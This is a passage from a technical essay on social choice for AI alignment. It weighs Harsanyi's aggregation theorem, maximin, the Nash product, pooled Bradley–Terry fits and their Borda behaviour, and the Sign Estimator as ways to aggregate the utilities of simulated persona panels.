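The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. Expected-utility theory places four conditions on preferences over lotteries. They must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if p is better than q, mixing each with the same chance of any third lottery leaves the mixture with p better than the mixture with q. The fourth condition is continuity, which means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse than q. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose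 preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Harsanyi assumed that every individual's preferences over lotteries meet the four conditions and that the collective's preferences do too. He added one link between them, called Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. Let U₁ to Uₙ be expected-utility functions for the n individuals and W one for the collective. The theorem states that there are then numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

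W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The conclusion is surprisingly strong, since none of the premises mentions addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Each is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, and so is the collective. If the collective gives a utility of 0 to two coconuts, it follows that

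W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

One term on the right-hand side depends only on Ann's fruit, and the other only on Bob's. When Bob's fruit is fixed, the collective must follow Ann's preferences over lotteries, so Ann's term is her utility times some weight. By the same argument, Bob's term is his utility times some weight.

This version of the proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. A persona panel has no such freedom, because its outcomes are states of the world that all the personas share. Nobody can give a carbon tax to one persona and withhold it from another. The general proof avoids the assumption in three steps:

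1. Each lottery gives a list of n expected utilities, one per individual. Two lotteries with the same list leave every individual indifferent, so the collective is indifferent too. W therefore depends only on the list.
2. If someone mixes two lotteries half and half, every individual's expected utility lies midway between its old values, and so does the collective's. The same is true of any other proportions.
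3. A function that preserves all such mixtures is a weighted sum plus a constant.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but does not determine them. Under Pareto indifference alone, they can be negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, keeps this weak condition on purpose, so that the collective may do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when nobody else cares about the choice. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger condition, which is that the collective prefers p to q whenever somebody prefers p to q and nobody prefers q to p.

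The weights also need not be unique. In the panel of one hundred, Group 2's utility for each outcome is exactly 1 minus Group 1's. The 33 members of Group 2 therefore cancel 33 members of Group 1, and a panel of only the other 19 members of Group 1 and the 15 members of Group 3 would produce the same collective ranking.

Even with positive weights, the theorem rules out little. Groups 1 and 2 are indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, while Group 3 strongly prefers B. The collective must rank B above the coin toss, so B cannot come last. Either A or C can come first. A does, for instance, if each member of Group 1 counts more than 6.4 times as much as any other persona. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with the majority's choice of A, but not with the evenly spaced utilities 3, 2 and 1, which make B exactly as good as the coin toss.

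Giving all personas equal weight has no definite meaning until each utility has a scale, because halving a persona's weight and doubling its utilities leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that Harsanyi later rescaled the individual utilities to make the weights equal, which the theorem does not justify. Peitler and Schlag fix the weights with additional axioms, which lead them to set the utility of each individual's worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, but other axioms would support other scales.

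### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument that does produce equal weights. He first sketched it in 1953, and people often confuse it with the theorem. In this argument, an observer must choose between social arrangements, with an equal chance of being any member of society and having that person's tastes. If the observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms and adopts each person's preferences when imagining that person's life, the observer will rank arrangements by average utility, giving each of the n members a weight of 1/n.

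This argument needs more assumptions than the aggregation theorem does. The observer has to judge whether it is better to be Ann with an apple than Bob with a strawberry, and it is unclear who is making that judgment once the observer has set aside all their own preferences. Mongin and Pivato add that the axioms give the observer a particular attitude to risk. Observers with different attitudes could reach different rankings.

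A language model that plays a hundred personas in turn differs from Harsanyi's observer because each persona compares outcomes only from its own position. The observer's average depends on comparisons between different people's positions, such as whether it is better to be the nurse with a carbon tax than the electrician without one. The citizen-assembly experiment included no questions of this kind.

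### The argument from choice data

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the mean without using lotteries. Choices do not fix the zero point of anyone's utilities, so many sets of utilities fit the same data. Shirali and colleagues therefore require an aggregation rule to give the same answer for all of these sets. They state in Proposition 3.1 that such a rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

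The proof starts with a function f that turns the list of individual utilities for an outcome into one collective utility. Adding arbitrary constants to the individuals' utilities must not affect how f compares two outcomes, so the difference in f can depend only on the differences in the individuals' utilities. The effect of two successive changes on f must then be the sum of their separate effects. Apart from highly irregular functions, only linear ones have this property.

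The proposition is slightly too strong as stated. It requires only that the order of the outcomes stay the same, and the exponential of a sum meets that requirement without being affine. But the proof holds if the trained model must also stay the same, because in the training method under study, the model depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

Among affine rules, Shirali and colleagues favour the plain mean, arguing that unequal weights would need a special justification. In their example, a language model gives two responses, and all users value the first at 0.5. Nine tenths of users slightly prefer the second, valuing it at 1, but the remaining tenth find it offensive and value it at −10. A majority therefore chooses the second response, even though its mean utility is −0.1 and the first's is 0.5. They also prove that nobody can learn the mean from choices alone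 without knowing which choices came from the same kind of person.

The proposition leaves the weights open, as Harsanyi's theorem does, and it assumes a common unit. Shirali and colleagues use the same curve to relate utility differences to choices for every person, so a given difference makes everyone's choices equally consistent. If one person's choices are simply noisier than another's, their units differ. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of one population favour a policy and 10% oppose it, while in a second population of the same size 30% favour it and 70% oppose it. If every supporter gains 1 and every opponent loses 1, the policy's average utility across both populations is positive. If the gains and losses in the second population are three times as large, the average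 is negative, though everyone makes the same choices. Once units can vary as freely as zero points, the only weighted sums that pass Shirali and colleagues' test give all the weight to one person.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise people's total well-being. The theorem adds up utilities that represent preferences over lotteries, and these may not measure how well off people are. In the panel of one hundred, Group 3 values A at 0, C at 1 and B at 10. On Harsanyi's reading, those personas are indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of B and a 90% chance of A. This indifference describes their attitude to gambles and does not establish that they want B ten times as much as they want C, or that they want B more than Group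 1 wants A.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which adding utilities gives priority to the worse off, which utilitarianism does not do. In the example, well-being has its own units and utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units each have a total utility of 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one has ten units and the other none, although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's theorem therefore links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, because a collective that adds the utilities of people who are cautious with their own well-being will also prefer equal distributions of it.

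Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calling the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". In her view, words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give them one. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the expected-utility axioms do not prove that these utilities measure strength of preference, but that the critics have not proved the opposite, and that further axioms could connect the two.

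Greaves's defence helps less with a persona panel, because the welfare that matters belongs to the people a persona represents, while the utilities come from a language model's predictions of their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, the fitted utilities also reflect how consistently a model chooses between guaranteed outcomes, not which gambles it accepts. They match the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem only if the two happen to agree.

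The Pareto condition is also disputed because it makes the collective ranking depend only on individual preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that approach altogether.

### Fairness between people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the collective should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose only one of two people can receive a benefit, which is worth 1 to either of them. One policy always gives it to the first person, while another assigns it by coin toss. Expected total utility is 1 under both policies, so Harsanyi's collective is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

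Harsanyi replied that a social observer should be as rational as anybody else, but Sen noted that he was assuming that rationality requires those axioms, which was the point in dispute. Harsanyi also argued that a second lottery adds nothing because birth is already a lottery in which anyone might have been the favoured person. That answer relies on the impartial observer and so has the same difficulties.

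Diamond's objection is a serious one, but it does not establish which rule should replace the mean, because egalitarians have to choose between equal chances and equal results. Mongin and Pivato describe a case with two people and two policies. The first policy gives one person 3 and the other 1 whatever happens. The second uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Both policies have an expected total of 4. The second is fairer beforehand, since each person can expect 2, but it always ends in greater inequality.

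### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities for its lotteries. In 1995 Philippe Mongin considered two people who form their own probabilities. They have different utilities but agree on at least one comparison, and both they and the collective maximise expected utility. Mongin showed that the collective can respect their unanimous preferences, including strict ones, only if the two people hold identical beliefs.

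A variation on one of Mongin and Pivato's examples shows why. Suppose a policy will bring one persona a gain of 10 and another a loss of 12, but nobody knows which of them will gain. Each thinks it has a 60% chance of gaining, so each expects a benefit of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 and favours the policy. Yet their total utility will fall by 2 whoever gains. A collective that adds utilities must therefore reject a policy that both personas want, but they agree only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right.

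Averaging the beliefs does not always help. Mongin and Pivato imagine two people who begin with the same probabilities for three possibilities: 49%, 2% and 49%. One learns that the third is false and the other learns that the first is false. Their combined information implies that the second is true, but the average of their revised beliefs gives it a probability of only 4%.

Andrew Critch, Stuart Russell and Nishant Desai studied the same problem for artificial agents. Suppose an agent serves people with different beliefs and seeks a plan such that no other plan is better for all of them by their own estimates. It must give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs predict events better. With fixed weights, it would miss gains that everyone expects from bets on their disagreements. Pitis objects that this is the wrong aim when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and suggests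 applying the agent's probabilities to everyone's utilities instead.

The problem remains even when a persona panel compares outcomes that are presented as certain, such as a national carbon tax. The tax's value to a persona depends on how the persona expects it to affect fuel prices, jobs and the climate, and Democratic and Republican personas are likely to expect different effects. Averaging their utilities for the tax therefore mixes disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Researchers could reduce this mixing by describing the consequences as part of each outcome, though any description will leave something to guess.

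### What is known about personas and lotteries

The evidence that language models have coherent utilities comes mostly from choices between guaranteed outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, utilities fitted to seven models in four subject areas predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. This supports the existence of a ranking but does not test independence or continuity. Mazeika and colleagues did include lotteries in *Utility Engineering*, and found that a lottery's utility came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. However, they tested the models' ordinary answers rather than those of simulated citizens.

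*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four expected-utility conditions on several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the conditions more often, while those that answered at once often failed basic requirements. The simulated citizens of 2025 ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so they belong to the less reliable group. Prompting a small reasoning model to feel an emotion made it only slightly less consistent but drastically changed its attitude to risk. When prompted to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A persona prompt also makes a model respond as somebody else, so a few words in a profile could change utilities derived from lotteries just as much.

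*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) separately tested whether ten Llama models have transitive preferences over gambles, using five sets of gambles and six ways of presenting them. A mixture of several transitive rankings described most of the models better than a single ranking with noise. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct showed substantial violations of both accounts. A mixture of rankings is not enough for Harsanyi's theorem, which requires one stable utility per individual.

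*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), the study closest to citizen personas, found that models made reasonable decisions for given profiles in simple gambles but did worse on more complex ones. Age and gender did not appear to affect the models' attitudes to risk or loss, although both matter in studies of people. If this holds for other traits, utilities inferred from personas' choices in gambles will reflect the model more than the citizens.

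No published test seems to cover census personas choosing between lotteries over states of the world, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could set a persona's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. For every other outcome, they could then find what chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, the persona considers equally good. If it rates a carbon tax as equal to a 60% chance and a kayak as equal to a 20% chance, it should rate a coin toss between the two as equal to a 40% chance. Personas that fail such checks don't have the kind of utilities that Harsanyi's theorem adds up.

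Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain a third argument, which does not use lotteries. Marcus Fleming published it in 1952, and Harsanyi endorsed it. It assumes that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant. With at least three people and some technical conditions, the collective ranking must then be a sum of individual utilities. But the argument measures one person's gains by the gains to others that would be equally good, so it requires outcomes that affect a few people at a time. It also takes those moral comparisons as given, though the aggregation rule was supposed to supply them.

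### Maximin and the Nash product

Maximin, another welfare function, ranks each outcome by the utility of the person worst off under it. In the panel of one hundred, the lowest utility is 0 under both A and C, and 0.5 under B, so maximin selects B and leaves A and C tied.

The philosopher John Rawls argued for maximin in 1971 from a position much like that of Harsanyi's observer. He thought that people who know nothing about their place in society have no basis for assigning probabilities to it and should secure the best minimum they can. Maximin also avoids a common objection to the mean, which is that it lets large gains for some people make up for the misery of others. Its weakness is that a tiny improvement for the worst-off persona outweighs any loss to the rest that leaves them above the minimum.

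Maximin also depends on each persona's zero point. If every member of Group 1 had utilities lower by 2, the personas would make the same choices, but the lowest utilities would become −1 for A, −1.5 for B and −2 for C. Maximin would then choose A, while the order of the means would not change. Shirali and colleagues exclude maximin for this reason.

The Nash product multiplies the personas' gains over some baseline instead of adding them. Its advantage over the mean is that no persona can gain influence by using bigger numbers. If one persona's utilities all become ten times larger, every product does too, so the ranking stays the same. The product also favours balance, because doubling a small gain helps as much as doubling a large one. With 0 as the baseline, it selects B from the panel, since A and C each leave some personas with nothing and so their products are 0.

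Both rules can rank the coin toss above giving the benefit to one person outright, as Diamond does. When one person gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets nothing, the minimum and the product are both 0. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so if the rules are applied to expected utilities, the minimum rises to 0.5 and the product to 0.25. The collective then violates the expected-utility axioms, because it prefers a lottery to each of its possible results. Anyone who finds Diamond's example convincing will be willing to accept that violation.

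A more practical difficulty with the Nash product is that it needs a baseline, while the mean does not. The present is a natural baseline in bargaining, but some personas will consider many outcomes worse than the present, and a product of gains and losses makes no sense as a measure of welfare. Using each persona's worst outcome as the baseline avoids losses but gives every persona a veto over that outcome. With 100 personas, up to 100 of the 373 outcomes in the citizen-assembly experiment could score 0 and tie for last, however much the other 99 personas valued them.

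## The case for one fit to everyone's choices

The mean, maximin and the Nash product all need a separate utility for each persona. To use the mean, for example, researchers can fit a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model to each persona's answers and then average the fitted utilities. A pooled fit, which ignores who gave which answer, takes fewer resources. Developers of language models already use pooled fits in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses and the developers fit one reward model to all the comparisons.

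One might expect the two procedures to give roughly the same utility. They can rank outcomes differently, however, even with unlimited data.

### What pooling saves

The citizen-assembly experiment has 12,746 questions, which compare each outcome with others about 68 times. If 100 personas each answered every question once, they would give about 1.27 million answers, 17 times the number of votes in the experiment. Even that might not be enough to measure the gaps between utilities. When a persona never contradicts itself, the Bradley–Terry model fits its answers better and better as the utilities move further apart, so there is no finite best fit. Researchers then have to repeat questions or penalise large utilities. In a pooled fit, disagreement between personas is most of what keeps the utilities finite.

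Pooling also works with very sparse data, even one answer per persona, as in the experiment of Mazeika and colleagues, and it doesn't require a record of who gave each answer. These advantages matter a great deal with human annotators, who answer a few questions and leave, but less with personas, because researchers know which persona gave each answer and can question it again.

Knowing who made each choice lets researchers recover people's mean utility, which Shirali and colleagues proved is impossible from anonymous choices. They also found that even two linked answers from each of many people help, because researchers can then estimate how much people differ on a pair of options and partly correct the fit.

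If every type of person answers each question and each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, the mean utility can be recovered exactly from the unanimous answers. This works because the odds that all types choose x rather than all choosing y are e raised to the sum of their utility differences. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the mean on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled fit. But a hundred personas will almost never be unanimous on a divisive question, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method of this kind must discard every disagreement. They advise fitting each type separately and averaging the results, even though this takes more work.

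### The Borda theorem

In the eighteenth century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that gives an option no points for a last place, one point for the place above, and so on. An option's Borda score is its points divided by the highest possible total, which equals its average vote share against the other options. In the panel of one hundred, A wins 52% of the vote against each rival, B wins 48% against A and 67% against C, and C wins 48% against A and 33% against B. The Borda scores are therefore 0.52 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.405 for C.

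A pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks outcomes in this order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for models trained on human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The theorem assumes that each outcome can take any utility, that the researchers ask about all pairs equally often, and that a finite best fit exists. Let s(x, z) be the vote share of x against z, and let σ(u(x) − u(z)) be the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

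1. A small increase in u(x) changes the cross-entropy loss at a rate proportional to the sum, over all other outcomes z, of σ(u(x) − u(z)) − s(x, z). At the best fit this sum is zero, so the average predicted share of x equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score.
2. If u(x) is greater than u(y), the model predicts that x does better than y against every third outcome and that x beats y. The average predicted share of x is therefore higher.
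3. It follows that x has the higher Borda score. The same argument covers ties, so the two orders are identical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large utilities, which guarantees a finite best fit without changing the order.

The theorem concerns averages, and the fit can be wrong about every pair. No single utility reproduces the three vote shares in the panel of one hundred, so the fit only approximates them, placing B 0.15 above A and A 0.31 above C.

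| Pair | Actual vote share | Share predicted by the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 46% |
| A over C | 52% | 58% |
| B over C | 67% | 61% |

Each prediction is off by about six percentage points because the errors for each outcome must cancel out. The fit also reverses the majority's preference for A over B, so a pooled fit can contradict a majority order even when there is one.

Replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting would restore that order. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, and A comes first. Researchers who use majority labels to reduce noise are therefore also choosing a different aggregation rule.

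The theorem does not hold exactly for the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use, because that model gives more weight to errors on pairs with lopsided votes. The two models should usually produce similar rankings when the votes are close.

### Compromise and mediocrity

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an outcome's Borda score is the fraction of outcomes a persona likes less, averaged across personas, with ties counting half. A pooled fit is thus a kind of mean that uses each persona's ranks instead of their utilities. Group 3's utility of 10 for B counts as a first place, as would a utility of 2. No persona gains influence by using bigger numbers, and the researchers do not have to put the personas' utilities on a common scale.

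Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over intense support or narrow majorities. In the panel of one hundred, B is broadly acceptable, since nobody ranks it last. This is a good reason to prefer the Borda order to the majority order, and it requires only ordinal information.

Mean utility gives the same order for this panel, B, A, C, but only by coincidence. If every member of Group 1 valued A at 10 instead of 1, A's mean would rise to 5.2 and A would come first. No vote would change, so the pooled fit would still rank B first.

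Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of ignoring such differences with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who needed the information. But they also warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether ranks are better than utilities depends on whether extreme utilities reflect real need.

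Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks outcomes in the same order as the mean if personas' deviations from the mean behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every outcome, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition is unlikely to hold for a list that includes both a kayak and a carbon tax, because people differ far more about the tax. In an artificial test, they numbered outcomes from 0 to 1 and set each outcome's mean utility to its number. Everyone agreed about outcomes below 0.8, but half the population valued those above 0.8 at zero and the other half at twice their number. The pooled fit closely followed the Borda scores, which were the same for an outcome with a mean of 0.9 as for one with a mean of 0.4. They also prove that the fit can order outcomes differently from the mean even when a majority prefers the outcome with the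 higher mean in every pair.

Critics think that favoring compromise means favoring mediocrity. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of reader assign the following values to summaries of different lengths.

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, and medium ones have a mean of 1. The pooled fit still ranks medium first, because medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. A reader who values long summaries at 4 already chooses them over medium ones 95% of the time, so a much stronger preference could raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

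I don't count this example as a clear failure, because a medium summary gives every reader something, while each alternative gives two types of reader nothing. Maximin would also choose the medium summary. The objection is stronger when nobody likes the compromise much and the alternatives would leave nobody badly off.

The rule can also select a compromise only if it is among the listed outcomes. With two outcomes, the Borda order is the same as the majority order. In Shirali and colleagues' earlier example, nine tenths of users slightly prefer a response that the rest find offensive. That response gets 56% of the votes, so the pooled fit ranks it first.

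### Which outcomes the researchers compare

When a single respondent follows the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the fit. With a mixed panel, it can also change the ranking, because a Borda score averages an option's results over its opponents. In the panel of one hundred, B leads because it does well against C. If researchers draw pairs at random but draw C less than about 12% of the time, and A and B equally often, A comes first instead.

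Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in how often responses are drawn can change which one the pooled fit ranks highest. In their example, one type of person values responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest mean value, at 5, and wins 50.2% of the vote against A. But A wins 57.5% against C, while B wins 52.0%. When C makes up 2% of the draws and A and B are equally common, the pooled fit ranks B highest. At 4%, it ranks A highest. More data would not correct this, and they found similar sensitivity in real survey questions.

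The pooled fit also depends on how noisy people's answers are. If all three responses are equally common, the fit ranks the first one highest. Halving everyone's utilities makes their choices noisier and moves the second response to the top, although neither type's ranking has changed.

This matters in practice for persona panels because Mazeika and colleagues' sampling method deliberately favours pairs with similar fitted utilities. Different outcomes are then compared with different alternatives, so the fitted order may not match the Borda order over the full list. Researchers who want a pooled fit should draw pairs uniformly, even though this is less efficient.

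Even with uniform sampling, researchers must decide which outcomes to list, and that choice can reverse how the pooled fit ranks two outcomes. Suppose the first type of citizen values one outcome at 6 and another at 1, while the second type values them at 3 and 9. The pooled fit prefers the second outcome. If the researchers add a third outcome that both types value at 2, which is neither type's favourite, the fit prefers the first outcome to the second, with Borda scores of about 0.62 and 0.55 when each outcome also counts as tying with itself. Adding the third outcome doesn't change the order of the first two by mean value or the majority's choice between them.

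Near-duplicate options cause the same problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust if adding a near-copy of an existing option barely changes the fitted utilities, and prove that the standard pooled fit is not robust. In the panel of one hundred, suppose the list contains seven wordings of B instead of one, and the personas split evenly between the wordings. B then loses first place because each extra wording gives A another narrow victory.

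They also ran a demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The pooled fit gave the highest average score to descriptions that featured romance. After they added near-copies to the data, descriptions that featured art scored highest on average.

Their remedy weights each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option on the list. In one example, three options at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth option next to the last one takes most of that option's weight but leaves the other two with 0.34 and 0.24. Weighting each comparison by the product of its two options' weights makes the fit robust, and kept the scores for Paris almost unchanged.

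Procaccia and colleagues built the Paris example to show the problem, so it is not evidence of how common near-copies are in real data. The remedy also requires a measure of distance between options. Two descriptions of Paris are easy to recognize as similar, but it is harder to say whether a carbon tax of $40 a tonne and one of $80 are two outcomes or one. Researchers would have to decide this before the panel votes, and their decision would affect the target.

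### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

When every outcome has its own adjustable utility, a pooled fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If all personas prefer x to y, x does at least as well as y against every other outcome and also beats y, so x has the higher Borda score. But scoring outcomes the panel has not compared requires a formula that computes utilities from their features, and the guarantee can then fail.

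*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear formulas, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add the results. In its example, outcomes a, b and c have two features, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger camp values the sum of the features, so it ranks the outcomes a, b, c. The smaller camp dislikes the first feature and ignores the second, so it ranks them c, b, a. Since the camps split identically on every pair, the best fit puts b exactly halfway between a and c. A linear formula can do this only by giving the second feature a coefficient of zero.

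An added outcome could have slightly less of the first feature than c and exceed c in the second by twice that difference. Both camps would prefer it to c, but the fitted formula depends only on the first feature, so it ranks the new outcome below c. Ge and colleagues add such a near-copy of each of the three outcomes. The additions barely change the fit, so the formula still reverses the preference both camps share.

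They prove that the same failure can occur with a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and that these losses can also contradict the majority order even when a linear formula could match it. Any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also reverse a unanimous preference, so pooling is not the only cause. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top in order of pairwise victories, while respecting unanimity and allowing only rankings that a linear formula can produce.

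More flexible formulas do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They explain that disagreement between voters penalises large utility differences, which limits the differences the fit can assign. The fit uses these limited differences for the most common comparisons and for those between very different outcomes, and may leave none for a unanimous preference between two similar outcomes. In an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and span equal distances, a linear fit satisfies unanimity but can still contradict the majority.

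Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far individual utilities must depart from a linear formula to respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. These departures cannot help with new outcomes, so they also choose the formula itself to make fewer errors. On a dataset of real deliberations, their formula violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit, a modest gain that left many violations.

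Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity becomes rarer as the number of voters grows. This is true when voters compare two similar chatbot responses, but a hundred personas could easily agree that a kayak is better than an asteroid strike. The fit will probably get such pairs right because the options are far apart. It is more likely to make mistakes on small improvements that everyone would welcome.

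### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the order of mean utilities from pooled data. They first explain why the standard pooled fit misses this order. They assume that each person has one coefficient for each feature and that the feature differences between paired options are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's coefficients, up to scale. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing the first option of a pair. Decisive people therefore get less weight, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

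The formula that Aouad and colleagues derive implies that the fit limits the influence of very decisive people, which is milder than their conclusion that it ignores the most decisive people altogether. A very decisive person has a small weight but large coefficients, and the product of the two levels off at a fixed size instead of falling to zero. Somebody with coefficients a hundred times the usual size therefore has about the same influence as somebody with coefficients ten times the usual size. This matches the Borda theorem, under which strong feelings cannot count for more than a first or last place.

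In their simplest example, 70% of people value a new option at 1 compared with the status quo, and 30% value it at −10. The mean is −2.3, so the option loses under averaging. But the mild supporters choose it 73% of the time, which gives it 51.2% of all choices even if the opponents never choose it. The option therefore wins under the pooled fit, however strongly the opponents dislike it.

The Sign Estimator replaces the cross-entropy loss with a count of wrong predictions, so it chooses the utility that mispredicts the fewest recorded choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of the means if people's deviations from the mean are symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviation is as common as its mirror image. Under symmetry, two options with equal means split the choices evenly, and raising one option's mean raises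 its share, so the option with the higher mean always wins a majority.

The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. It rules out cases where a majority with mild preferences faces a minority with strong ones, as in the 70/30 example. In that example, the new option still gets 51.2% of the choices, so the Sign Estimator accepts it too. When every outcome has its own utility, the method is equivalent to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. For the panel of one hundred, it gives the majority order A, B, C, whereas the mean gives B, A, C.

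The method also has practical drawbacks. Standard training cannot directly minimise the number of wrong predictions, so the method uses a smooth approximation and gradually sharpens it. In theory the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. This is still much better than earlier general methods, whose performance deteriorates rapidly as the number of features grows.

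Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 personas from a larger set of digital twins, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each persona and estimated the chance that the persona would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted 2,880 coefficients to each persona's estimates, using features from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and treated the average of the 200 sets of coefficients as the truth.

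The researchers used these fitted personas to generate anonymous choices and compared several methods. They measured error by the angle between the estimated and true coefficients, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation, and by how often the estimate and the truth disagreed about which response was better. With 200,000 choices, the Sign Estimator reduced the angle from the standard pooled fit's 63° to 41°, and the disagreement rate from about 12% to 8%. The researchers had not made the personas symmetric, so the Sign Estimator can help even when its main assumption does not hold exactly.

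Another method used identities to sort people into groups and fitted a separate utility to each group. It beat the standard fit with two groups but did worse with three or five, and the Sign Estimator outperformed it in all three cases. Under the sampling design, each simulated user answered only five questions, so this comparison does not show that identities are useless.

Disagreement among the personas probably explains only part of the standard fit's error, which was already 63° when two personas' probabilities on the same question typically differed by only ten percentage points. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' coefficients by twelve, the standard fit's error rose to 74°, while the Sign Estimator's rose from 42° to 50°. The standard fit's disagreement rate rose from 11.6% to 18.2%, and the Sign Estimator's from 8.2% to 11.2%. The Sign Estimator's advantage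 grew on both measures, so more varied panels may gain more from using it.

The experiment is weaker evidence for pooling personas than for pooling people. Aouad and colleagues had to fit every persona separately, from nearly 8.8 million estimated probabilities, before they could tell which estimate was closer to the mean. Researchers with that many answers from a simulated panel can average the separate fits directly, if they are willing to treat the personas' utilities as comparable.

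## The case for keeping disagreement in the target

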